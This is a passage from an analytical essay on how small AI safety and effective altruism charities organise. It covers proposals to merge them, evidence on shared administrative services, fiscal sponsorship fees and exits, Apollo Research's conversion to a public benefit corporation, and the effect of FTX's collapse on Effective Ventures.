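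He proposes more fiscal sponsorship, more mergers, and "labs" divisions where a team could test an idea before deciding whether to leave, but he does not want one central organization. He would still set up separate charities for projects that carry serious legal risk or evaluate other organizations. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX hurt every project inside the umbrella charity Effective Ventures, but it did not persuade him that organizations must stay tiny.

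Gooen's evidence from business is weak. He notes that Apple's value rose from $30 billion in 2005 to $2.7 trillion, while all the startups backed by the accelerator Y Combinator were together worth about $600 billion. Ben West replied that relative growth is a better measure, and that Airbnb grew about 46,000-fold after Y Combinator's investment, compared with 90-fold for Apple. But Airbnb is one of the accelerator's great successes, so that comparison isn't fair either.

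Other replies were about motivation and focus. Joel Tan, of the research group CEARCH, argued that founders and early employees work much harder because the organization feels like theirs. Nick Laing, who runs a small health charity in Uganda, thought that most charities should do one thing for many years, and that staff at the big aid agencies there get used to working slowly. Joel McGuire cited a 2023 economics paper by Akcigit and Goldschlag, which found that when inventors join established companies, their pay rises by 12.6% compared with inventors who join young firms, but their innovative output falls by 6% to 11%. Gooen suspected that the paper's measure missed innovations that become valuable later as part of a larger product.

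A commenter called Jason considered a merger of twenty tiny charities whose funders keep restricting three-quarters of the money to the original projects, with the rest covering administration. The new organization would have hardly any money to move around, and its staff would remain tied to the projects that paid for them. Its bookkeeping would be cheaper, but it would gain little of the flexibility that Gooen cares about most. Jason also worried about concentrated power, and about employees losing their jobs when a large organization lost interest in their project. A two-person charity with a year's grant and six months of reserves is fairly secure by comparison.

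Wildeford blamed the funders. In his view, they like to bet on new, small organizations and are reluctant to commit for several years. He also thought a large organization can't easily plan around $1 million that may not come again. If he is right, the charities would be worse off merging before the grants change.

One commenter, Angelina Li, spent ten minutes going through a list of effective altruism organizations to find candidates for merger, and found it harder than she expected. Her best ideas were shared infrastructure for animal advocacy and for national fundraising groups, and she saw good reasons for policy and regional groups to stay separate. Rohin Shah pointed out that the list left out most of the small AI organizations. Gooen thought some AI safety groups would be among the easiest to partly combine, but he didn't want to upset anyone by naming them.

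### Hobbhahn, Kidd and the case for founders

Marius Hobbhahn made nearly the opposite argument the same year. He had just co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and he admitted that this made him biased. He agreed that joining an existing organization is normally wiser than starting one, but argued that AI safety organizations were rejecting many capable applicants and growing too slowly to absorb them. He guessed that the field had two to twenty times as many usable people as places, depending on how much training they would need first.

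If so, new organizations would hire people who would otherwise do no safety work, and if half of these organizations failed, their staff could apply elsewhere with more experience. In the terms of the free-entry model, a newcomer takes almost nothing from the others, so its set-up costs are probably worth paying.

This depends on how good the rejected applicants are. Hobbhahn based his range on intuition from his own hiring round, other people's rejections and conversations with employers, and said he had no solid method. His proposal also required founders and mentors, who are scarcer than applicants. One critic argued that most people who could found an organization could be senior managers in an existing one, and that a large organization adds more jobs than a small one growing at the same percentage rate. Hobbhahn answered that, at the pace of hiring at the time, a new organization could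 build a team faster, and that someone with an unusual research plan might not fit anywhere else.

The field has since grown roughly as he wanted, by adding organizations, but much more slowly. He thought it should grow tenfold every two years. The headcount estimates in the first section imply that it grew about 2.75-fold between 2022 and 2025.

Hobbhahn also claimed that operations was not a bottleneck. He had worried about it before starting Apollo, but then found plenty of good operations people who wanted to enter the field, as well as sponsors and service providers who could help. His experience supports shared infrastructure as much as it supports separate organizations. Through luck or care, Apollo also had an experienced chief operating officer soon after it began, while Coordinal's founder had no one comparable.

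In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues that the field gives researchers more status, pay and access to good offices than it gives founders, so people who could build organizations do research or leave. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion and says so. He reports that applications from would-be MATS mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. At those rates, fellow applications would rise almost sixfold in three years, while the number of working researchers would only double.

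A commenter who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs community spaces, replied that if the aim is simply to employ more people, the existing large organizations can hire plenty of them. His deeper objection was that a bad safety organization may carry on for years because it has no customers to lose, as a startup does, so its founders need their own understanding of the problem. He expected many young founders to end up selling AI companies training environments only loosely related to safety. Kidd knew of two such startups, compared with about 150 organizations he thought were helping.

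Neel Nanda, who mentors at MATS and researches interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), was also skeptical. He argued that founders constantly have to make hard judgments without a mentor, and often never find out which ones were wrong. He struggled to name a successful organization that had no highly experienced co-founder. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, but he thought people could learn to run training programmes or advocacy groups by doing it.

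Another respondent came close to the argument about variety. They thought the point of founding something is to do what everyone else has missed, and that nobody should start the fifth company testing AI models or the fourth interpretability lab. Incubators and funders may push people towards these ideas because advisers already recognize them as good.

Funders have since moved in both directions. Kidd wanted grant calls aimed at new organizations, and Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind comes close to that. Its grant to Resolution means that a new organization no longer has to be small. AI may also weaken Hobbhahn's argument that a large pool of rejected junior researchers is a reason to open more organizations. Kidd expects AI to take over more of the work of researchers who mainly run experiments, while demand rises for people who can manage others.

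### Does pooling administration save money?

Shared administration seems obviously cheaper, and governments have made very optimistic forecasts on that basis. British central government expected savings of 25% to 40%, and consultants in the United States thought federal agencies could cut $47 billion from their $125 billion in back-office spending.

In a 2014 survey by Schwarz, 72 American public bodies that used shared services reported saving 3.5% on average, though they had expected to save 11%. Half had saved nothing or were paying more, while the rest reported savings of 5% to 50%. The 3.5% average may be too high, because the sample included few customers, and they reported lower savings than the people who managed the services.

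Elston and Dixon (2017) ran a better test on English local councils in *The Effect of Shared Service Centers on Administrative Intensity*. From 2010, central government cut councils' grants severely and encouraged them to share work such as payroll, legal advice and IT. Elston and Dixon followed 317 of the 353 councils from 2008 to 2016. They calculated what proportion of each council's spending went on administration and how quickly that proportion changed. They also scored each council on how much work it shared, giving more weight to arrangements that covered more tasks and more partners, and sorted the councils into four levels.

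Councils that shared more did not reduce the proportion of their spending that went to administration any faster. Each level up the study's scale was associated with a change of +0.07 (standard error 0.06), which is toward more administration but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result held after controlling for population, deprivation and type of council. It also held for district councils, the smallest type, which spent an average of 36% on administration and should have had the most to save.

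The later published analysis found a small rise in the administrative share of councils that shared professional services such as law and audit, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Austerity in English local government*. The 2017 estimate also showed a rise, but it was not statistically significant. *Should councils collaborate?* (Dixon and Elston, 2019) also examined 44 district councils that shared tax collection. Their costs per home fell no faster than those of other districts, and they collected 97.6% of the tax due, compared with 98.0% elsewhere.

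Sharing doesn't always save money. Partners have to agree on procedures and hold meetings. They often have incompatible software, which is expensive to replace. Some clients keep a few of their own staff to check or repeat the shared team's work.

The study's data show when a shared service began, but not when each council joined or how much work it kept for itself. Elston and Dixon acknowledge that they would probably miss small savings. Councils also chose whether to share, so the ones that did may have differed in ways the study didn't control for. Still, savings of 25% to 40% across most of the back office should have been at least partly visible in the data.

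This result does not apply directly to a five-person research group. An English council serves about 218,000 people on average and already has departments for this work, so spreading its fixed costs over more work would save it little. A new charity would save much more relative to its size, and it has no old software to replace or finance staff to lay off. The council evidence is a better guide to what would happen if three established forty-person organizations tried to merge their finance teams.

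Research on size within single organizations is also mixed. Elston and Dixon review decades of it and find more studies that support economies of scale in administration than studies that contradict them. Larger hospitals and universities tend to spend proportionately less on administration, as do some labor unions. Other studies of unions, and one of churches, found the opposite. Large organizations save on routine work but also add departments, which need people to coordinate them.

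Savings from size also depend on the type of work. Most of these studies found that management gets cheaper as organizations grow, but clerical and professional work doesn't. One from 1992 found that larger organizations in nearly every industry had proportionately more accounting, personnel and purchasing staff. Much of that research predates modern payroll software, which costs about the same to set up for ten people as for a hundred. But a lawyer's hour of advice on an employment dispute can't serve two charities at once, and a small charity can already buy that hour without joining a shared arrangement.

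The IRS's estimates for tax returns are narrower but come from charities themselves. The hours needed to prepare a return depend little on income, so a host that files one return for twenty projects should save a good deal of work, although someone still has to account for each project's grants separately.

Sharing may also have benefits that don't appear in the budget. A charity has a serious problem if its only bookkeeper falls ill before payday, while a larger finance team can cover for an absence. But Elston and Bel's *Do shared services improve resilience?* found only mixed support for the idea that sharing helped district councils cope with the Covid-19 pandemic.

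## Fiscal sponsorship

A team that joins a fiscal sponsor works under the sponsor's charitable status and usually uses its payroll, accounts and insurance. The team can often take donations within weeks instead of waiting about six months for the IRS to approve its own charitable status. In return, the team pays the sponsor a share of its money and gives the sponsor the final say over spending. Under comprehensive sponsorship, the sponsor also owns the team's research.

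### How a grant reaches the project

If a foundation wants to give $500,000 to three researchers who have no legal entity, the researchers first have to find a sponsor that will take them. Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit that hosts a handful of outside teams, promises a yes or no within two weeks of an introductory call in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. It considers whether the work is charitable, who is paying for it and whether it has room for the team. SparkWell, a programme of the charity Anti Entropy, also vets the funders. It wants applicants to have money confirmed or a funder close to agreeing, so a team usually has to look for a funder and a sponsor at the same time. At Tides Center, a large general sponsor, about ten weeks pass between an application deadline and the start date.

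The team and the sponsor then sign an agreement that covers each side's duties, the fee and how either can leave. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) surveyed 100 US sponsors for Social Impact Commons, which advises sponsors, and the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, their professional association. Of the sponsors that answered the question about agreements, 92% use a standard one with every project. Astera Institute, which publishes a handbook for new nonprofits, warns that project leaders who break the agreement may be personally liable.

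The foundation pays the $500,000 to the sponsor, not to the researchers. Ashgro, which specializes in sponsoring AI safety projects, explains in its *FAQs* that some grantmakers, most often private foundations and donor-advised funds, give only to public charities. The sponsor also faces the public support test for all its projects together, so a project with a single big donor doesn't have to pass it alone. But the sponsor must actually control the money. If it merely forwards donations to a project unrelated to its mission, the IRS may treat it as a conduit, and donors could lose their tax deduction.

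Most sponsors charge a fee that is a percentage of income, often due as soon as the money arrives. A 7% fee on this grant would be $35,000.

The remaining $465,000 goes into a restricted fund, which the sponsor may spend only on this project. The fund is often a line in the sponsor's accounts rather than a separate bank account, so its safety depends on good bookkeeping. Of the sponsors that Petkeviciute and colleagues surveyed, 77% tracked project money separately from their own, 12% did not, and the rest weren't sure. About two-thirds kept the interest on project money for their general operations. If the team spends its $465,000 evenly over a year and the account pays 4%, the interest comes to about $9,300. If the sponsor keeps it, the real price of sponsorship rises from 7% of the grant to nearly 9%.

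Under comprehensive sponsorship, the sponsor hires the three researchers onto its own payroll. To buy a laptop or a flight, the team uses a company card or asks the sponsor to pay, and the sponsor checks that the grant allows the purchase. Ashgro has an online portal where project leaders can see how much money they have left. Only about a third of the surveyed sponsors give projects that kind of direct access, up from 4% in 2006.

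The researchers report to the foundation on their work, usually with spending figures from the sponsor. The sponsor includes the project in its own annual return, so the project doesn't file one. This saves work but makes the project harder for outsiders to check, because sponsors report their finances in aggregate (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Fiscal Sponsorship Is On the Rise*, 2023).

### Who employs the staff and owns the work

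All of this describes comprehensive sponsorship (Model A). According to *Fiscal Sponsorship*, Educopia offers both main models and accepts all legal responsibility for a Model A project, its employees and its activities. Under pre-approved grant sponsorship (Model C), the project's own legal entity has that responsibility instead.

| | Comprehensive (Model A) | Pre-approved grant (Model C) |
|---|---|---|
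| Who employs the staff | The sponsor | The project's own entity |
| Who owns the research, code and data | The sponsor, unless the agreement gives them to someone else | The project's own entity, subject to the grant terms |
| Who is liable for the project's work | The sponsor | The project's own entity |
| What the sponsor must control | Everything the project does | Whether the project uses the grants for charitable purposes |
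| What leaving involves | Moving staff, money, contracts and property | Ending the grant relationship |

Model A saves far more work than Model C. A Model C project can skip or postpone applying for charitable status, but it still has to run its own payroll, keep its own books and buy its own insurance. Model C makes most sense for a team that already has an entity and is waiting for IRS approval, or for a foreign organization that wants American donations.

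Under Model A, the founder gives up control of the project. The founder becomes an employee of the sponsor and has to follow its rules on hiring, expenses and travel, and the sponsor's board can close the project. In the 2023 survey, 74% of sponsors gave projects no role in their governance.

A group that might start a company should care a great deal about who owns its intellectual property, because it may have to buy its own code back from the sponsor. Ownership may not matter to a group that publishes everything.

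The sponsor also protects the project's leaders from some legal risk, but a lawsuit over one project could reach money that the sponsor holds for others, as it could in an umbrella institution. Ashgro can't support candidates for office and can devote only limited resources to influencing legislation. The lobbying limit covers Ashgro as a whole, so lobbying by one policy project reduces how much the others can do.

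### What AI safety projects pay

Ashgro charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, staff and complexity. It looks for projects that are temporary or too small to run their own charity, such as a lone researcher with a grant or a new five-person policy group. SparkWell charges 7% of the money a project receives and expects the project to become independent within 6, 12 or 24 months. Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of what a project spends and requires it to spend at least $100,000 a year.

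The Players Philanthropy Fund takes projects in almost any charitable field. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a fee of 6% on deposits and states that other charges may apply. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund* reports that the fund hosts about 600 projects and requires an annual budget of at least $30,000. As of March 2023, its clients included 60 organizations that already had 501(c)(3) status, which suggests that some organizations still want outside administrative help after they register.

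Rethink Priorities' fee for new projects typically starts at 14%, according to its *Special Projects*. The fee also covers running hiring rounds, helping with visas, organizing events and training managers.

Under a different model, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) has offered free help to university research groups, such as buying equipment or hiring experts, when the university's own procedures make this difficult or impossible. A team without a university affiliation would need to find such help elsewhere. Donors fund BERI's work. By July 2022, it had received over $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

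| Provider | Fee | Entry requirement | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10% of revenue | AI safety focus, mainly grants or donations | Accounting, tax, expenses, staff administration, balance portal |
| SparkWell | 7% of money received | Funding secured or likely, stay of at least six months | Bank account, card, bookkeeping, monthly check-ins, help with becoming independent |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | $100,000 of spending a year | Payroll, contracts, filings, bookkeeping |
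| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% of deposits, other charges possible | $30,000 budget a year | Project bank account, bookkeeping, expenses, donor receipts |
| Rethink Priorities | From 14% | Fit with its mission | Payroll, accounting, recruitment, visas, events, management training |
| BERI | Free | University affiliation | Purchases, travel, research support staff |

If the same $500,000 grant had to cover the fee as well as the work, Convergence Analysis would charge about $32,700, leaving $467,300 for the project. Rethink Priorities would charge 14% of the grant, or $70,000, leaving $430,000. The difference is about $37,300, or roughly 370 hours of work at $100 an hour.

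Rethink Priorities could still be the better deal for a team that has to recruit two people and get a visa for one of them, because Convergence leaves recruitment and management to the team. But if the three researchers in the example are the whole team and none needs a visa, they would be paying Rethink Priorities for a lot of help they don't use. Doubling the fee also halves the break-even budget, unless the extra services save the team more money or time.

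Whether a sponsor charges its fee on money received or money spent matters if a team leaves early. If the team left after spending half of its money, SparkWell would have charged $35,000, because it takes 7% of everything the project receives. Convergence, which charges on spending, would have charged about $16,400. A team with a three-year grant should ask a sponsor that charges on receipt whether it refunds any of the fee.

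### Whether fees cover the sponsors' costs

Most of these fees are low by general American standards. In the survey by Petkeviciute and colleagues, sponsors offering only Model A charged 8% to 12% of revenue, and those offering only Model C charged 6% to 8%. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives a typical range of 5% to 15%, while Astera Institute gives 10% to 20%. Educopia charges 15% under Model A and 10% under Model C for projects that join after June 2026.

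A low fee may mean that the sponsor is efficient, that it does little, or that someone else covers part of its costs. Convergence has its own research programmes and presumably needs finance staff for them anyway, so a few extra teams may cost it relatively little. A funder that gives a low-fee sponsor a grant to cover its losses still pays for administration, but through the grant instead of through fees.

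In the survey, 78% of sponsors reported recovering most or all of their costs, but only 54% said they budget and track the full cost of sponsorship, so some of the 78% must have been guessing. About half of the sponsors with annual expenses below $10 million did not recover their costs. Petkeviciute and colleagues give this figure as 48% in one place and 54% in another.

Only 39 sponsors gave enough information to compare their cost recovery with what they spent on serving their projects. Most of those that fully covered their costs spent less than 10% of their projects' total expenses on this work, while most that recovered little or nothing spent more than 20%. If small AI safety sponsors have similar costs, a 7% fee won't cover those costs.

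The survey has weaknesses. Only 14% of the 696 organizations contacted gave usable answers, mostly about 2021 and 2022. Social Impact Commons also has an interest in showing that fees fall short, because it wants philanthropists to fund sponsors directly. But Andrew Schulman, a consultant to both sponsors and projects, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that most sponsors can't sustain themselves on fees. The Center for Effective Philanthropy has published the same argument about fiscal hosts and recommends that funders support their core costs over several years.

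Larger sponsors seem to need fewer finance staff per project. Sponsors with fewer than ten projects had an average of 0.87 full-time people working on finance and accounting, compared with 7.36 at those with over 100. That is about eight times as many people for at least ten times as many projects, and usually far more. Some of the difference may arise because large portfolios can include many tiny, simpler projects. Still, this evidence is more favorable to shared administration than the English council study was, probably because sponsors often take on projects before those projects have any administrative staff of their own.

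Sponsors also have limited capacity. In the year the survey covered, they took in 1,944 projects and turned away 897. More than a quarter temporarily stopped accepting projects, and 80% of those cited a lack of capacity. Even Tides Center paused in 2020 because transactions were growing faster than its ability to handle them. A funder that wants more sponsored teams may therefore have to pay for more sponsor staff first, especially where fees don't cover the cost of a new project.

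### Rethink Priorities' record

In 2024, Rethink Priorities sponsored or incubated seven projects, including Apollo Research and Epoch. It expected them to spend $6.45 million that year, an average of about $920,000 each. It had four full-time staff running their operations for much of the year, or one for about every $1.6 million of expected spending.

By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had supported 15 projects with $19.7 million in direct costs since the programme began, and the team had grown to five. The team had completed 16 hiring rounds, brought 114 people onto projects' staff (42 of whom it recruited itself), and obtained 32 American and British work visas.

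The numbers show that a small team can do a large amount of administration, but not whether it was good value. At today's minimum fee, the projects' 2024 spending would bring in about $900,000, or about $226,000 for each of the four staff. Besides salaries, that has to pay for the sponsor's accountants, lawyers, insurance and senior managers. The programme runs on its fees without a subsidy, which probably helps explain why they are twice SparkWell's.

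Fiscal sponsorship is hard to get. Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest by the end of 2025, about 13 for every project it supported. Many of those teams may have lacked funding or found another sponsor, so a funded AI safety team's chances are probably better than 1 in 13.

Sponsored teams praise the service. Apollo's chief operating officer said it let the organization launch far more quickly. Epoch's director said it freed hundreds of hours and made the recent hiring rounds possible. The head of Consultants for Impact, which helps consultants change careers, said sponsorship had allowed her to work on the group full time and expand the team. She attributed nearly 90% of the group's impact over the past year to those two changes.

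Other sponsors collect similar comments. A project leader at SparkWell reported that their project was operating within weeks. In *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, Ashgro quotes the coordinator of AI Safety Info, who says Ashgro shielded the project from bureaucracy and helped it pay a global team.

These statements are probably sincere, but they are weak evidence. The sponsors chose which ones to publish and had little reason to include any from projects they had rejected, delayed or let down. Leaders whose projects are still sponsored also have a reason to be positive, because the sponsor employs their staff and holds their money. The 90% figure is an opinion, since nobody knows how fast these teams would have grown on their own.

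The hours saved should also be compared with what else the fee could buy. A project with $1 million a year pays at least $140,000 at 14%, which might be enough to hire its own operations manager. Truthful AI, a research group, moved to Rethink Priorities from another sponsor, and its choice is slightly better evidence because it could compare the two. Sponsors could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how long projects wait for their first payroll, how many hours founders still spend on administration and how long it takes to leave.

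### How a project leaves

Sponsored projects are more likely to stop or suspend their work than to become independent. In one year, 979 projects at the sponsors surveyed by Petkeviciute and colleagues stopped or suspended their work, while 442 moved out. Of those 442, 49% became independent charities and 28% went to another sponsor. One advantage of sponsorship is that when a project ends, there is no charity to dissolve.

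Some projects grow very large before they leave their fiscal sponsor. Trails, a mental health programme for schools, had a budget of nearly $20 million inside Tides Center when it was preparing to incorporate in 2023. But a bigger project has more staff, contracts and records to move.

Astera Institute recommends planning an exit three to six months ahead. The new entity should be registered and have a bank account before the staff move, so that nobody misses a payday. The team and the sponsor then agree on a date and on any help that will continue afterwards.

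Transferring the money is often the slowest part of leaving a sponsor. The sponsor may not know the team's final balance until it has settled the last bills, after the team has gone. It can then pass on what remains as an exit grant, but some sponsors will make that grant only to another 501(c)(3). If the new organization doesn't have that status yet, it can wait, ask the sponsor to make the grant under stricter monitoring rules, or spend the money down before leaving. The original donor's conditions can also rule out a transfer. Because the IRS takes a long time to process applications, a team that needs its own exemption first should apply well before its last six months with the sponsor.

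The staff usually resign from the sponsor and start at the new entity the next day. Anyone on a work visa may need the new entity to sponsor their visa first. The team also has to move laptops, supplier contracts, software accounts, old emails and any personal data, and may need legal advice about moving the personal data. If the sponsor owns valuable intellectual property, an outside firm may have to appraise it.

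Sentient Futures started as a project called AI for Animals inside Hive, a charity for animal advocates, and separated after its focus drifted away from Hive's. Hive reports that full independence came about nine months after the decision to separate. It deliberately moved slowly to give the new team time, and thinks three to five months would often be enough.

Deciding whether to separate was the hardest part. Hive first leaned towards keeping the project, until experienced operations staff warned that long-term sponsorship can become a heavy burden for a small charity and make it unclear who is responsible for what. The two teams then wrote a shared plan with a named person and a deadline for every task. They still spent a lot of time separating accounts, and supporters and funders kept confusing the two organizations. Sentient Futures also took on costs that Hive had covered, such as bookkeeping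 and insurance.

Hive advises starting to separate a project from its host as soon as their missions clearly differ, because every month adds more shared systems to untangle. Its experience is most relevant to sponsors that host projects as a sideline, since a dedicated sponsor should already have an exit procedure.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research's exit from its fiscal sponsor raised a harder problem, because it was leaving a charity to become a business. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose legal purpose includes a public mission. Demand for its research and tests was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also wanted to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents, and raised a seed round to pay for them.

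A charity can't give valuable property to a company to benefit the company's investors. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted and bought it from the nonprofit at the appraised value. Apollo had told its philanthropic funders that it might become a company, and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023.

The purchase was much better than taking the code without paying, but it leaves some doubt about whether the price was fair. Nobody can value an AI safety lab's research methods very precisely, and Apollo's leaders knew more about them than any outside firm could. Apollo also chose the valuer and did not give the price in its announcement. Because the payment was one-off, if the work later proves to be worth far more, the gain will go to the shareholders and not to the charity whose donors paid for the research.

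The nonprofit keeps the payment and its other remaining funds. Apollo had not settled the details in January, but it wanted the money to support the nonprofit's original mission, for example by funding research into how AI models hide their aims.

A sponsor's board also no longer has the final say over Apollo. One of the company's three directors holds a "mission seat", which lets that director put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, is the first to hold it. If the board grows to six, the company will add a second mission seat. At either size, mission directors hold a third of the seats, so the other directors can outvote them unless the company's rules give them extra powers.

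A team considering both paths should settle in its first sponsorship agreement who will own the work, who would choose a valuer and whether the sponsor would sell. A sponsor has little reason to refuse these terms before the code is worth anything.

### When the sponsor closes

A project may also have to leave because its sponsor stops offering sponsorship. Rethink Charity, a separate organization from Rethink Priorities, decided to wind down its sponsorship programme in 2022 because it was restructuring and thought that other sponsors now offered services at least as good for a comparable price. As alternatives, it named Rethink Priorities, the Players Philanthropy Fund and EV Operations, part of Effective Ventures, which later had troubles of its own. Rethink Charity worked with its remaining projects on their next steps.

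Open Collective Foundation sponsored groups that it called collectives. In February 2024, its board announced that it would dissolve the foundation by the end of the year, and the sponsorship programme ended on September 30. *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reports that the gradual closure gave many collectives time to form their own charities or find new sponsors, but that many others had to shut down. By October, a single employee was handling the dissolution, and the former collectives' accounts on the Open Collective platform had been frozen.

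Seven months' notice isn't long for a group that needs its own charitable status, though it is decent by the standards of a small grant. At the IRS's early 2026 processing speed, a group that submitted the full application at the start of March might have heard back in September, with only a few weeks to spare.

A sponsor's sudden failure is much worse. In 2012, the International Humanities Center, a sponsor in Los Angeles, collapsed because it didn't have enough money of its own to cover its costs. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that nearly 200 small organizations lost access to donations meant for them. California responded by requiring sponsors to carry liability insurance. Greg Colvin, the lawyer who wrote the standard book on fiscal sponsorship, calls such failures rare but catastrophic for the projects, and says some happen because a sponsor grows faster than its management.

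The risk is easy to miss because a sponsor can hold millions of dollars for its projects and still be short of money itself. In the 2023 survey, 22% of sponsors had less than a month of cash, and another 26% had between one and three months. Many larger sponsors had healthier balances in their projects' funds than in their own. A sponsor in that position may be tempted to borrow from the projects to pay its staff.

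A team can reduce the danger by asking for the sponsor's latest accounts and checking how long the sponsor could operate without new income. It can also ask for a separate bank account, which the Fiscal Sponsor Directory lists among the Players Philanthropy Fund's services, and for a promise to transfer the balance promptly if the sponsor closes. The Players Philanthropy Fund lets either side end the agreement with 60 days' notice, so a project can leave easily but could also have only two months to find another sponsor if the fund ends the agreement.

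The funder can protect itself more simply by paying in instalments. If it pays quarterly, a sponsor that fails will hold at most three months of a project's money, instead of an entire three-year grant.

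## Umbrella institutions that host several teams

An umbrella institution is legally much like a comprehensive fiscal sponsor, but its teams tend to be larger and stay for years, and they may be better known to the public than the host is. A sponsor with 600 small projects can drop one that causes trouble, but an umbrella that gets most of its income from four or five teams can't easily do that, so each of its teams has good reason to care how the others behave.

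### What the teams share

The teams share one board with limited time. If its unpaid members meet for two hours a month and oversee twelve teams, they have an average of less than ten minutes for each team, because they also need time for the institution itself.

The hosted teams also share legal liability, whether the claim comes from a landlord, a dismissed employee or the creditors of a bankrupt donor. Restrictions on donations offer some protection. In some jurisdictions, creditors can't take money given for a particular project, provided the charity has kept its accounts properly.

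Any loss then falls on the institution's own reserves. Suppose ten teams hold $1 million each in restricted funds and the institution has $200,000 of its own. One team loses its funder and spends its fund down to $100,000, but still has $500,000 of rent and salaries to pay. The institution owes the other $400,000, which is twice its reserves. It will become insolvent unless donors release money they gave to other teams or it can raise enough by charging every team more.

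An umbrella institution's shared policies affect its teams every week, and a single set of rules will be too strict for some teams and too loose for others. A group that makes grants to strangers needs stricter financial checks than a group that writes papers, and a podcast needs more freedom to speak than either.

Reputation is the hardest thing for hosted teams to keep separate, because regulators and journalists use the institution's legal name. A team can explain that it had nothing to do with another team's scandal, but both teams' staff contracts and bank statements carry that name.

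### Effective Ventures before FTX failed

Effective Ventures is the best-documented umbrella organization in this field. It began in 2011 as a legal home for two young projects: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. It was originally called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a name now used by one of its projects, which runs conferences and supports local groups.

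Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one British and one American, each with its own board. Projects could therefore hire staff and receive tax-deductible donations in both countries. By November 2022 they hosted about a dozen projects. Several were important to AI safety, including GovAI, the course provider BlueDot Impact, and Forethought, which studies how society might handle a transition to superintelligent AI.

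In 2024, Zachary Robinson described what he had found when he became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023. The projects' combined budget had passed $100 million, but the administration still suited a much smaller organization. Neither charity had a chief executive, so unpaid boards made the executive decisions. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the projects operating in Britain, while the American charity had no full-time in-house lawyer.

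Effective Ventures also controlled its money poorly. In 2022 some projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised but not yet paid. In effect, they were spending the umbrella's general funds without approval. Effective Ventures had no procedure for a project that ran out of money, and no policy for a project whose risks threatened the others. Robinson understands that the boards had begun to discuss reforms before FTX collapsed, but they had carried out few of them.

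### How the collapse reached the other projects

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. One trustee of the British charity was chief executive of FTX's foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to its charitable operations. Both had to withdraw from every discussion of the matter, so the board handled the crisis without two of its members.

The charities then had to work out how much FTX money they held, which was difficult because some had gone to one charity or the other, they had already spent some on salaries and events, and some had never arrived. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's part was about $4.2 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which leaves around $22.5 million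 for the American one. The payment came entirely from FTX's own money and from donors who knew about the settlement and supported it. The projects could therefore tell new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors.

The restrictions on communication affected many more projects than the debt did. In November and December 2022, staff and board members at every project needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. From February 2023, they needed it only for comments on Effective Ventures' relationship with FTX or on its legal structure. The lawyers had strongly advised silence because a careless statement from one project could help someone sue the charity that housed all of them.

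Robinson thinks the policy was too strict. When he and his colleagues pressed the outside lawyers, they often found the advice was broader than necessary, but hardly anyone had time to do this. The policy kept some of the people who knew most about FTX from explaining what had happened, and Robinson believes they lost a lot of trust as a result. He is still unsure whether the policy was a mistake overall, since it may have prevented lawsuits.

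Other effects had little to do with FTX's money. Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, said the board told the group to stop its pledge drive under a cautious general rule, because the board didn't have time to consider exceptions. The boards met twice a week for many months, even after they hired chief executives. One staff member told Robinson in late December that they were about to have their first day off since the collapse. An outside law firm, Mintz, interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Its investigation and related work cost more than $750,000, not counting staff time.

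Both boards changed completely. *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)*, the charity's entry in the British company register at Companies House, dates the last departures to March 2024. Some members were exhausted, some could contribute little because they had withdrawn from all FTX business, and some disagreed with the leadership. One left after a misconduct allegation unrelated to FTX. That allegation led to new harassment policies for every project, so it also created work for all of them.

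### What the regulator found

The Charity Commission opened a formal inquiry into the British charity in December 2022 and published its report in May 2024. It concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the bankruptcy. They had set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money that the charity held at the time, and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency so that handling it wouldn't expose them to money-laundering charges.

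The Charity Commission was less satisfied with the years before. The charity had financial policies but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. New trustees did not have to declare conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. The inquiry found no evidence that a trustee had acted against the charity's interests or that a conflict over the FTX Foundation's money had gone unmanaged, but it thought the weak process had exposed the charity to risk.

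This is a fairly mild verdict. The Commission asked whether trustees had protected one charity's money and met their legal duties, not whether the umbrella was a good idea. It didn't consider whether the arrangement had harmed Giving What We Can or GovAI, because neither was a separate legal entity.

### Breaking up the umbrella

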